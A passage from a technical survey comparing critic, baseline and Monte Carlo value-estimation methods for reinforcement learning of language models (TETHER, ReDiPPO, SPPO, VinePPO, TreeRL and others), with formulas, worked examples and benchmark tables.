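The privileged critic also had higher explained variance than the ordinary one in all four settings. The differences in explained variance and reward were smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses and largest on Sudoku. To judge a Sudoku move, an ordinary critic has to work out whether the partial grid can still lead to a full solution, whereas the privileged critic can check the move against the solved grid.

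These results are training rewards averaged over two or three runs, so they do not show whether the policies improved on new benchmarks. The two critics used the same hardware, but the group baseline used less, so comparing the critics with each other is fairer than comparing either with the baseline.

In another Reasoning Gym test, lowering the policy's λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the reward with either critic. At 0.999888, the final reward is still weighted about 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. The best λ may therefore lie in a narrow range that comparing only 0.95 and 1 would miss.

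### TETHER: mixing the critic with the group baseline

The average reward of the other responses in a group can itself be seen as a very simple privileged critic, which reads their rewards and ignores the prefix. TETHER, the second method in *Le Critique*, mixes this average with an ordinary critic's prediction:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\, V_\phi(s_{i,t}), \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = R_i - b_{i,t}$$

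Here $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. The weight ρ starts at 0, which gives the group baseline, and a value of 1 would give the critic alone. After each batch, TETHER finds the ρ that would have predicted the rewards with the smallest squared error:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum (R - b^{\text{LOO}})(V_\phi - b^{\text{LOO}})}{\sum (V_\phi - b^{\text{LOO}})^2}$$

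It then updates a running average, which keeps 95% of the old weight, and uses the result for the next batch, because using it for the same batch would make the baseline depend on that batch's own rewards.

For example, suppose four responses to different prompts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The group average is 0.5 for each, and the critic predicts 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1. The formula gives ρ = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Each baseline alone has a mean squared error of 0.25, while the mixture predicts 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 and has an error of 0.225. EVPO would not use this critic, because it uses the critic only when explained variance is positive, and here it is zero.

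Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER on three tasks with grouped responses (Reasoning Gym, CodeIO and Sudoku) and on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems with feedback from a proof checker. TETHER achieved higher reward than the ordinary critic on all four. It beat the group baseline on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku.

The final ρ was also highest on Sudoku, the task where the ordinary critic had performed worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic became useful later in training, but that relying on it from the start had already held the policy back. They did not test TETHER with a privileged critic.

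### Faster learning and overfitting in BPCO

Qi and colleagues gave hidden information to the critic in BPCO, whose base recipe the previous section describes. On their small set of 1,460 mathematics problems, access to the reference answers made the training reward rise faster and increased explained variance. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined.

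The policy never saw the answers, so it could not have copied them from its input. More likely, less noisy updates let it fit the small training set sooner, and further training then made it worse overall. On 40,300 problems, the same change improved both training speed and AIME accuracy. Official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one.

### ReDiPPO: using disagreement between two critics

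Zhang and colleagues train two critics on the same rewards, one with the reference answer and one without. The critic with the answer supplies the advantage. The absolute difference between the two predictions, $e_t$, determines how much weight each token receives:

$$w_t = \text{clip}\left(1 + \frac{e_t - \mu_e}{\sigma_e},\ 0.5,\ 2\right)$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences in the batch. Suppose both are 0.1. If the critics predict 0.2 and 0.5 for a prefix, the difference is 0.3, and the weight of 3 is clipped to 2. If they differ by only 0.05, the weight is 0.5.

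The weights depend on the prefix and the answer, not on the next token, so they do not make a worse token look better at a given prefix. They do change how much each prefix counts, so the policy no longer follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Large differences tended to occur in harder responses. Accuracy was 87.25% in the fifth of responses with the smallest average difference and 53.81% in the fifth with the largest.

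The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the better of two methods without a critic, DAPO and GSPO.

| Model | PPO | Critic with the answer | Full ReDiPPO | Best method without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.66 | 54.77 | 56.03 | 54.46 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.71 | 73.29 | 73.90 | 73.15 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 39.51 | 40.54 | 41.13 | 40.47 |

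Giving the critic the answer improved PPO by 0.6 to 1.1 points, but that change alone put PPO at most 0.3 points ahead of the best method without a critic. Reweighting accounted for about half of the total gain over PPO on the two Qwen3 models and just over a third on OLMo3.

Seeing the answer helped the critic most near the end of a response. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, explained variance in the last tenth was 0.548 with the answer and 0.191 without it. By then the response may contain a result that the critic can compare with the answer.

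### Short answers or full solutions

It is unclear whether giving the critic a full solution works better than giving it only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the solution helped their critic identify correct responses more at the middle of the response, while the answer helped more in the last fifth. The policy trained with answers scored 59.58% on AIME 2024, against 58.46% with solutions, in one run each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single solution may bias the critic against other valid methods.

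Wu and colleagues, who include several members of the ReDiPPO team, found the opposite. Replacing the solution and answer with the answer alone lowered their average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.28% to 54.59%. Their critic received the solution and, separately, the answer, which may have preserved the answer's benefit near the end. The comparison also changed the input to a second component, a copy of the policy that reads the solution and adjusts the size of some positive advantages.

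That second component borrows from self-distillation, which trains the policy to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution. Imitation changes the training objective, because the copy may favor steps that the policy cannot continue from without the solution. In the VASPO experiments, self-distillation alone lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 49.76% to 34.80%. Giving the solution only to the critic raised the average on four benchmarks to 55.74%, compared with 53.50% for PPO.

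### When no reference answer exists

The critic can use other responses to the same prompt instead of a reference answer, as in the CodeIO experiment. Liang and colleagues developed this approach for mathematics in πPPO. For each response it evaluates, the critic also receives one correct and one incorrect response from the same group, labeled as such. If all the other responses are correct, it receives two of them. If all are incorrect, it receives two of them and the reference answer, so πPPO still needs reference answers for the hardest problems.

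The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for different critic inputs.

| Extra input to the critic | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| Reference answer only | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Two responses without labels | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Two labeled responses with the same outcome | 43.6 | 48.6 |
| One correct and one incorrect response, labeled | 50.3 | 51.6 |

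DAPO, the strongest baseline, scored 46.2 and 49.3. Most of the gain required both the labels and the contrast between a success and a failure. The critic's predicted value changes also tracked Monte Carlo value changes better on steps that analyse the problem or carry out a calculation, with the correlation rising from near zero to about 0.2. πPPO's lead did not clearly extend beyond mathematics, since πPPO and the methods without a critic scored within a point of each other on two general benchmarks.

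Giving the critic other responses to read requires sampling several per prompt, which loses one of the main advantages of using a critic. Wen and colleagues avoid this by giving the critic a correct solution from an earlier attempt at the same problem, which lowered its error. They train the critic both with and without the solution because some problems have no successful attempt yet.

In preference-based RLHF, there is usually no single correct answer to give the critic. It could instead receive other responses with their reward-model scores, or a human-written response, without biasing the gradient at λ = 1. None of these studies tested either option with a reward model trained on human preferences. A single human-written response may also be a poor guide, because a very different response can score just as high.

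The nearest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues' rubric task with open-ended prompts, where giving the critic the grading rubric raised explained variance but did not improve the policy. They suggest that the task may have been too simple for the rubric to matter.

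## Values per token, per segment, per turn or per prompt

Hidden information makes a critic's predictions easier. Training can also rely on fewer predictions by assigning credit to units larger than a single token. The unit can be a segment of a response, a turn (one message or tool call by an agent) or the whole response. All the results in this section use rewards from automatically checked answers or rewards built into simulated tasks, not learned reward models.

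### One response scored at four levels

Suppose an agent completes a task in two turns and earns a reward of 1. Each turn has four tokens, split into two segments of two. The table gives the advantages at λ = 0, where a unit's advantage is the change in value from its first token to the start of the next unit.

| Token | Turn and segment | Critic's value before it | Per token | Per segment | Per turn | Whole response |
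|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, A | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, A | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1, B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2, C | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2, D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2, D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the critic's 0.3 before token 4 is wrong and the true value is 0.6, the advantage should be 0.2 instead of −0.1 for token 3, and 0.1 instead of 0.4 for token 4. The other three columns stay the same because they don't use that prediction, but they assign credit more coarsely. Token 2 lowered the chance of success by 0.2, but it gets a positive advantage when the unit is a turn or the whole response.

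Larger units also mean fewer bootstrapping steps. In a trajectory of ten turns with 300 tokens each, applying λ = 0.95 once per turn gives the final reward a weight of $0.95^9$, or 63%, in the first turn's advantage estimate. If λ applies at every token instead, that weight is practically zero.

At λ = 1 there is no bootstrapping at any level, so unit size changes only the baseline. An accurate critic should do better with a value for every token, because a longer prefix contains more information about the outcome. Larger units can reduce noise at λ = 1 only if the token-level predictions are poor.

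### Segments that begin at unlikely tokens

In *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a new segment begins wherever the policy writes a token to which it had given a probability below 0.2. The idea is that text within one reasoning step is predictable, while a change of direction is not. The method, SAE, keeps the ordinary token-level critic and changes only the recursion for the advantages:

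$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if token } t+1 \text{ begins a segment}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each token still has its own baseline. In the example, with λ = 0, SAE gives token 1 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and token 2 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with a pretrained critic. SAE averaged 40.98% on four benchmarks, compared with 38.89% for PPO with length-adaptive λ (α = 0.2) and 38.76% for PPO with λ = 1. GRPO reached 38.08% at step 400 before its performance collapsed. SAE also scored higher than GRPO and PPO with λ = 1 with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on coding and science problems.

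The reason SAE works is less clear. Gong and colleagues prove that longer segments tighten a bound on the bias, but the proof assumes segments of equal length and a critic whose errors shrink towards the end of the response. Using equal segments of $M$ tokens is much like using token-level GAE with λ raised to $\lambda^{1/M}$, which is 0.997 for λ = 0.95 and 20-token segments. In preliminary experiments, equal segments did not improve sample efficiency, so the position of the boundaries seems to matter. The exact threshold hardly mattered, however, since every setting from 0.05 to 0.9 beat the baselines on a four-billion-parameter model.

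SAE's advantages also correlated better with Monte Carlo advantages than GAE's did at any λ tested. This test favors SAE somewhat, because every token in a stretch of text had the same Monte Carlo advantage, equal to the change in Monte Carlo value across the stretch.

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) also moves the values and probability ratios to the segment level. It reports more stable training and higher accuracy than token-level PPO and GRPO. GenAC's critic, described earlier, likewise shares one value across a segment.

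### Turn-PPO for agents

An agent's trajectory divides naturally into turns, because the environment responds after each one. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat everything through the environment's latest message as the state and the agent's whole reply as the action. The critic estimates the value at the last token of that message, before the reply begins, so the estimate is a valid baseline for the reply. They then compute GAE over turns instead of tokens.

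They argue that a token-level critic faces two very different kinds of transition. Within a reply, the state grows by one token at a time, while between replies it grows by a block of text from the environment. They compared the methods on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives average rewards, which are on a different scale for each task.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
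|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's gains over token-level PPO are small on WebShop and large on Sokoban, at 19% and 29%. They come from more than the change in the unit of credit. Token-level PPO needed γ = λ = 1 because even slightly lower values made training diverge, while Turn-PPO worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. Turn-PPO also multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens in a reply and clips the product. If each token in a 100-token reply becomes 0.2% more likely, the product is 1.22, which is above the usual limit of 1.2. Turn-PPO therefore clipped far more often, and Li and colleagues say this made training smoother.

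A token-level critic can use turn-level scores directly if the environment provides them. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) keeps token-level values and GAE, and adds a reward at the last token of each turn.

### SPPO: the whole response as one action

The largest possible unit is the response itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, train a critic that reads only the prompt $x$ and predicts the probability of success. Every token in the response gets the same advantage:

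$$\hat A = R - V_\phi(x)$$

SPPO's critic learns from single outcomes with a cross-entropy loss, and the policy still uses PPO's clipping at each token. The result resembles a group baseline, but SPPO needs only one response per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, where GRPO uses eight responses per prompt.

| Model | Before training | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO | SPPO |
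|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.96 | 44.06 | 47.08 | 48.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.49 | 56.44 | 57.44 | 58.11 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is narrow. On the larger model, it comes entirely from AIME 2024, where SPPO scored 50.83 and GRPO 47.08. On the other four benchmarks, SPPO was level or slightly behind. Its speed advantage is larger, as it matched GRPO's best score 5.9 times faster. Predicting a prompt's difficulty seems to need less capacity than solving it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, the seven-billion-parameter policy reached an average score of 58.56, and peak memory fell by 12.8%.

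PPO's token-level critic separated correct from incorrect responses only near the end, so its earlier predictions added little except noise. Wang and colleagues call this the tail effect, and it is the more plausible of their two explanations for PPO's weaker results. The other is the bias that GAE accumulates over long responses, but their PPO baseline used λ = 1, so it had no bootstrapping bias. They also object that advantages vanish near the end of correct responses, but the same would happen with a perfect critic once success was nearly certain. PPO still collapsed with a cross-entropy value loss.

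SPPO's critic is only moderately accurate. Across 200 prompts, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the success rates measured over 64 attempts. Most prompts were either always or never solved, but the critic predicted about 0.8 for the easy ones and 0.5 for the hard ones. Each failure on an unsolvable prompt therefore gets an advantage of about −0.5. The effect cancels out on average but adds noise, whereas comparing responses within a group gives advantages of zero when every response fails.

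When every token in a response gets the same advantage, longer responses also weigh more in an average over tokens. Suppose a 100-token success has an advantage of 1 and a 300-token failure has −1. The average over responses is 0, but the average over tokens is −0.5. In *SPO++*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch in a method that replaces the critic with a running count of each prompt's successes and failures. Centring and scaling the advantages over tokens instead of responses raised their measure of early learning by 10.7 percentage points on simulated household tasks.

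### V0 and V0.5: predicting success from a track record

SPPO still has to update its critic as the policy changes. V0 (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) needs no updates during policy training. Its input includes 256 prompts that the policy has recently attempted, each marked as a success or failure. It uses this record to predict the policy's chance of success on a new prompt. The record changes as the policy improves, so the prediction changes too.

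V0 has three parts. A frozen embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, a small trained adapter reduces the vector to a short list of features, and TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, predicts the new prompt's result from the other 256. Training on success and failure alone would push V0 toward estimating only how strong the policy is, so an additional loss compares prompts attempted by the same policy and trains V0 to score the solved ones higher.

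Zhang and colleagues compared V0 with an ordinary prompt-level critic on responses collected during GRPO training of three models. The table gives the range of AUCs across the three models.

| Test | V0 | Ordinary critic |
|---|---|---|
| First pass through the training prompts | 0.88–0.89 | 0.64–0.73 |
| All passes | 0.88–0.91 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Prompts absent from the critic's training data | 0.69–0.71 | 0.51–0.56 |

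V0's lead is largest at the start, when an ordinary critic has trained on little data. The last row shows that both V0 and the critic depend heavily on having seen the prompts before, though V0's estimates remain somewhat informative for new ones.

Because V0 predicts before the policy answers, it can also be used to set how many responses to sample for each prompt. GRPO gets no learning signal from prompts that the policy always or never solves. Using V0 to allocate responses improved accuracy on OlympiadBench by about 2% over allocation without it.

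V0.5, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, combines V0's prediction $V$ with the average reward $\bar r$ of $k$ responses, where success earns 1 and failure −1:

$$b = w\,\bar r + (1-w)V, \qquad w = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 1/k}, \qquad \Delta^2 = \max\left(0,\ (\bar r - V)^2 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)$$

Suppose V0 predicts 0.2, which means a 60% chance of success. If three of four responses succeed, $\bar r$ is 0.5. The squared difference of 0.09 is below 1/4, so chance could explain it and the baseline stays at 0.2. If all four fail, the squared difference is 1.44, $w$ is 0.83 and the baseline drops to −0.79. V0.5 then samples more responses, up to 16, to settle the disagreement.

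On six mathematics benchmarks, V0.5 learned faster than GRPO and DAPO, with gains of over 10% on some. With the same total number of responses, V0.5 with fixed groups of four or eight responses per prompt also beat GRPO with groups of 16. Training with groups of one or two did not converge, so V0.5 does not replace a single-response critic. The test also favored V0, because its training data included records of the same policy model, probably on many of the same problems.

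Errors in V0's predictions add only noise to the advantages, because V0 predicts before the response is generated. Zhang and colleagues describe these errors as a bias that corrupts the advantages, but the bias in V0.5 comes from the weight $w$, which depends on the rewards of the responses being scored.

Even a perfect prompt-level critic can account only for differences between prompts. Accounting for what happens during generation, or showing where a response went wrong, requires values for later prefixes. V0 and V0.5 leave estimating values within a response to future work.

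### Why SAO found the opposite

Hou and colleagues also tested turn-level values, which they call step-level, in their work on SAO and found that these values made training worse. The table shows accuracy on mathematics with a Python tool after 400 training steps.

| Unit of value | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, average of its token values | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| Turn, value at its last token | 87.3 | 62.8 |
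| Token | 89.8 | 66.8 |

They conclude that token-level training gives both networks a more detailed signal. Four differences from the other studies could also explain the result.

The most important difference may be where the turn's value comes from. Turn-PPO takes it before the reply, while SAO's variants take it from the reply's own tokens. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 before a turn and 0.8 after it. Turn-PPO gives that turn an average advantage of 0.3. If the baseline is instead the value at the end of the turn, about 0.8, the average advantage is about zero, and with a perfect critic the policy would learn almost nothing. Using the average value over the turn's tokens as the baseline removes only part of the credit, yet that variant scored lower than the end-of-turn one, so this flaw cannot be the whole explanation. The flaw would do less damage with a critic whose predictions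 barely change within a turn.

The second difference is λ. Larger units help most when token-level GAE relies heavily on bootstrapping, but SAO's length-adaptive λ already limited bootstrapping at the token level, so larger units had little bias to remove. The step-level versions used the same formula for λ, with the number of turns instead of the number of tokens.

SAO also had a better-trained critic than most, whereas SPPO's published training command includes no critic warm-up. If SPPO's PPO baseline also had no warm-up, the comparison favored the level at which values are easiest to learn.

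Finally, the tasks differ in how much a turn contains. A turn in WebShop or Sokoban usually makes one decision, such as a click or a move, while a turn in SAO's mathematics runs can contain a long argument followed by a program. A single advantage for that whole turn cannot separate a good idea from a faulty calculation.

A newer experiment suggests that the token and turn levels complement each other. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used equally deep critics to compare token-level PPO, Turn-PPO and a combination of both on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The combination had the highest average success rate on both benchmarks. The error bars reflect repeated sampling from each trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

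VETTA's critic has separate value heads for turns and tokens. For token $j$ of turn $k$, the combined advantage is

$$\hat A_{k,j} = \hat A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(\hat A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{tok}}_k\right)$$

where $\bar A^{\text{tok}}_k$ is the average token advantage in the turn and α here scales the token-level part. GAE uses γ = λ = 0.95 between turns and γ = λ = 1 between tokens. With the token-level setting, all tokens in a turn have the same return, which cancels in the subtraction. The expression in brackets is then simply the turn's average token value minus the value before token $j$.

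For the first turn of the example, the average value is 0.45 and the differences are −0.05, −0.15, 0.05 and 0.15. Adding them to the turn's advantage of 0.2 gives 0.15, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35. Token 2, which lowered the predicted chance of success, now gets the least credit, and token 4, which raised it most, gets the most. The outcome affects only the turn's overall credit, so the accuracy of the division within a turn depends entirely on the token-level critic.

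## Monte Carlo rollouts and tree search in place of a learned critic

A Monte Carlo value is the average reward of several fresh continuations from a prefix. Researchers use these values to check critics, but they can also replace the critic in training. They need no pretraining, and they have no critic lag because the current policy generates the continuations. However, they are noisy, and generating the continuations takes compute. All the results in this section use automatically checked answers or rewards built into the task, not reward models trained on human preferences.

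### Restarting from a prefix

Kazemnejad and colleagues trace the idea to Trust Region Policy Optimization, a 2015 predecessor of PPO, whose "vine" variant branched extra rollouts from intermediate states. Text generation can restart from a prefix by re-entering its tokens, whereas Gym, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning, offers resets only to the initial state.

With a pass-or-fail reward, each continuation succeeds with probability $V$, the true value. The average of $K$ independent continuations therefore has a standard error of

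$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

With nine continuations, the standard error of the value estimate is $\sqrt{0.25/9}$, or about 0.17, when the true value is 0.5, and about 0.07 when it is 0.95.

The advantage of a step is the difference between two such averages. With nine continuations at each end, its error is about 0.24 when the value is near 0.5. The observed reward minus a perfect critic's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5. With one continuation at each end, the error is 0.71, which is worse than using the observed reward. Reducing the error to 0.01, the size of effect a single token might have, would take 5,000 continuations at each end, so the methods below assign credit to steps or segments instead of every token.

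### VinePPO

VinePPO, the 2024 method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, changes only how PPO computes its advantages:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 64 problems.
2. A simple rule splits each response into reasoning steps, mainly at line breaks and punctuation.
3. The policy writes nine fresh continuations from each step boundary, and their average reward is the value there.
4. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. All tokens in the step share this advantage.
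5. PPO updates the policy on the original responses and discards the continuations.

The policy gradient is unbiased for any number of continuations, before PPO's clipping, because both averages are correct in expectation.

One problem gives $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The policy set out to evaluate $f$ at 4, but the solution requires the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step had an advantage of −0.6, and the later steps that carried out the wrong plan had advantages of zero. In another response, two consecutive harmless steps received −0.3 and 0.4. Sampling noise could produce this pattern, because the advantages of neighboring steps both depend on the value estimate for the state between them. If that estimate is too low by chance, the first step gets too little credit and the second too much.

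Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the critic's predictions and VinePPO's estimates with averages over 256 continuations, using DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of these averages rose gradually to 65%, while VinePPO's share stayed between 70% and 90%. Each VinePPO estimate averages nine continuations, so it is a multiple of 1/9, and no multiple of 1/9 lies within 0.05 of 0.5. VinePPO's high share must therefore come mostly from prefixes with values near 0 or 1.

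The critic was much worse at comparing steps. For most of training, when given five possible next steps from the same prefix, it picked the best one about as often as random guessing would. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which again did not reveal this weakness.

The critic's error also grew as the response progressed, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic memorises openings that resemble its training data. Another likely reason is that true values move towards 0 or 1 near the end of a response, which makes Monte Carlo estimates less noisy but increases the error of a critic whose predictions change little.

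VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of two models and two datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods without reinforcement learning. Its lead was larger on MATH than on GSM8K, which has easier, grade-school problems. All methods trained on the same number of responses, but VinePPO generated many more to estimate the values of those it trained on. The table gives the time per training step on MATH and how much VinePPO saved in reaching PPO's best accuracy.

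| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The average step times are consistent with the time saving on the larger model. On the smaller model, they imply a factor of only 1.9, so the reported 3.0 is less certain. In these tests, increasing the number of continuations from one to three to nine raised the smaller model's accuracy and shortened the total time.

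PPO and VinePPO differ here in how they compute advantages as well as in how accurate their values are. PPO worked best with λ = 1, so its critic served only as a baseline, whereas VinePPO's advantages are changes in value from one step to the next, as with λ = 0. Part of VinePPO's gain may therefore come from assigning credit more locally, which accurate values make usable.

### How the cost grows

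Suppose a response has $T$ tokens and $M$ evenly spaced prefixes receive $K$ continuations each. A continuation covers on average half the response, so the extra generation is about

$$K \cdot M \cdot \frac{T}{2} \text{ tokens}$$

If the prefixes are a fixed $L$ tokens apart, then $M = T/L$ and the rollouts generate $KT^2/(2L)$ tokens, which grows with the square of the response length. The table uses this formula with nine continuations per prefix.

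| Response length | Prefixes valued | Extra tokens | Multiple of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 45,000 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 450,000 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.5 million | 450 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 450 million | 45,000 |

VinePPO's measured slowdown was 1.9 to 4.8 times, far smaller than these multiples, because its responses were at most 1,024 tokens long and inference software can generate many continuations in parallel. Parallel generation doesn't help enough when responses are tens of thousands of tokens long, so later methods value fewer prefixes or also train the policy on the continuations.

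### Segment policy optimization

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the prefixes for rollouts by how certain the policy was of the next token, because values can hardly change where that token is nearly inevitable. If 20 consecutive tokens each have a probability of 0.999, the policy writes exactly that passage 98% of the time, so the values before and after it differ by at most 0.02.

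For short solutions, SPO-chain starts a new segment after every fifth token whose probability is below a threshold. It estimates the value at each segment boundary from nine continuations, and a segment's advantage is the change in value from its start to its end. Only the segment's low-probability tokens receive this advantage, and the policy loss excludes the rest. With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, SPO-chain was more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text.

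The choice of tokens matters as much as the Monte Carlo values, as the accuracies on GSM8K show.

| Method | All tokens trained | Only unlikely tokens trained |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

SPO-chain leads ordinary GRPO by 11.0 points, but by only 3.1 when GRPO is trained on the same kind of tokens. The smaller gap is a better estimate of what local credit adds. Placing boundaries after every two unlikely tokens worked slightly better than after every five, while an interval of 100 was much worse.

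For longer reasoning, SPO-tree samples responses as a tree. The policy generates six openings, extends each in six ways, and completes each extension in six ways, which gives 216 responses. A node's value is the average value of its children. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of its siblings, the other segments that follow the same prefix. SPO-tree trains the policy on every segment with a non-zero advantage, so few samples are wasted.

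Sharing prefixes saves few tokens if the tree branches early. In the GSM8K runs, the tree branched after 30 and 60 tokens. If the responses were 300 tokens long, the tree would need 53,100 tokens instead of the 64,800 needed without sharing, a saving of 18%. Branching after 100 and 200 tokens would save 60%.

On MATH500 problems with a 2,000-token limit, SPO-tree remained more accurate than GRPO at equal training time. The table gives accuracy after further training with a 4,000-token limit.

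| Token limit at test time | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead almost disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish its answers. The training therefore mainly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, and there is little evidence that the model could solve many more problems.

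### TreeRL and its successors

In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with complete responses and branch where the policy was least certain. The policy first generates six responses to a problem. For each response, it then generates two new endings from just before each of the two tokens with the lowest probability, which gives 30 responses in total.

A node's value $V(s)$ is the share of correct responses among those that pass through it. Credit combines a comparison with all responses to the problem and a comparison with the parent node:

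$$\hat A(s) = \frac{\left(V(s) - V(\text{root})\right) + \left(V(s) - V(\text{parent})\right)}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of responses through the node. The division keeps shared text, which appears in several training sequences, from dominating the update.

Suppose 40% of all responses are correct, and two new endings sampled from the midpoint of a failed response both succeed. Two of the three responses that share the first half are then correct, so the first half has a value of 0.67 and receives a credit of (0.27 + 0.27)/√3 = 0.31. The original, failed ending receives −0.4 − 0.67 = −1.07, and each successful ending receives 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93. A group baseline without scaling would give −0.4 to every token of the failed response, including its promising first half.

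These values are rough, since an average over three responses has a standard error of 0.29 when the true value is 0.5. They are also slightly biased, because the original response always continues from the fork with an unlikely token and so is not a random continuation of that prefix.

The comparison method, ChainRL, samples 16 independent responses per problem. TreeRL achieved higher average accuracy than ChainRL over five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark on all three models: 44.5% against 41.6% on Qwen2.5-14B, 29.3% against 27.2% on GLM4-9B, and 65.8% against 64.5% on a distilled reasoning model.

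TreeRL and ChainRL had similar generation budgets. In a sampling test, the 30 responses took 12% more tokens than the 16 independent ones. But TreeRL's sampling takes about twice as long, because it can't generate the endings until the first responses are done, and the optimiser processes nearly twice as many sequences. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 responses, the Qwen2.5-14B average fell by 3.2 points, to about ChainRL's level. This suggests that the gain depends on getting more training sequences from each generated token, and that local credit alone does not produce it.

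*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for such budgets. Generating an ending from a random point takes about half as many tokens as generating a full response, so $M$ initial responses with $N$ extra endings each take as many tokens as $M(1+N/2)$ independent responses. TreeRL's 30 responses therefore take about as many tokens as 18 independent ones. This saving usually doesn't carry over to training. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) points out that most training software processes a shared prefix again for every sequence that contains it. Processing each prefix once would remove about 40% of the tokens in TreeRL's case.

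Later tree methods mostly change where to branch. *TreeHCA* (2026) describes several for agents. Tree-GRPO, from *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), branches at random steps and combines advantages within each tree with advantages across trees. AT²PO branches at uncertain steps and penalises repeated branching from one parent, while AEPO uses a pilot trajectory to divide the budget between new attempts and branches. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) lists methods for reasoning, including TreePO, which reuses more cached computation, and LATR, which prunes branches that remain too similar. TriGRPO, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), inserts actions from successful attempts into some branches. The policy learns these actions by imitation because it did not choose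 them.

### Restarting an agent's environment

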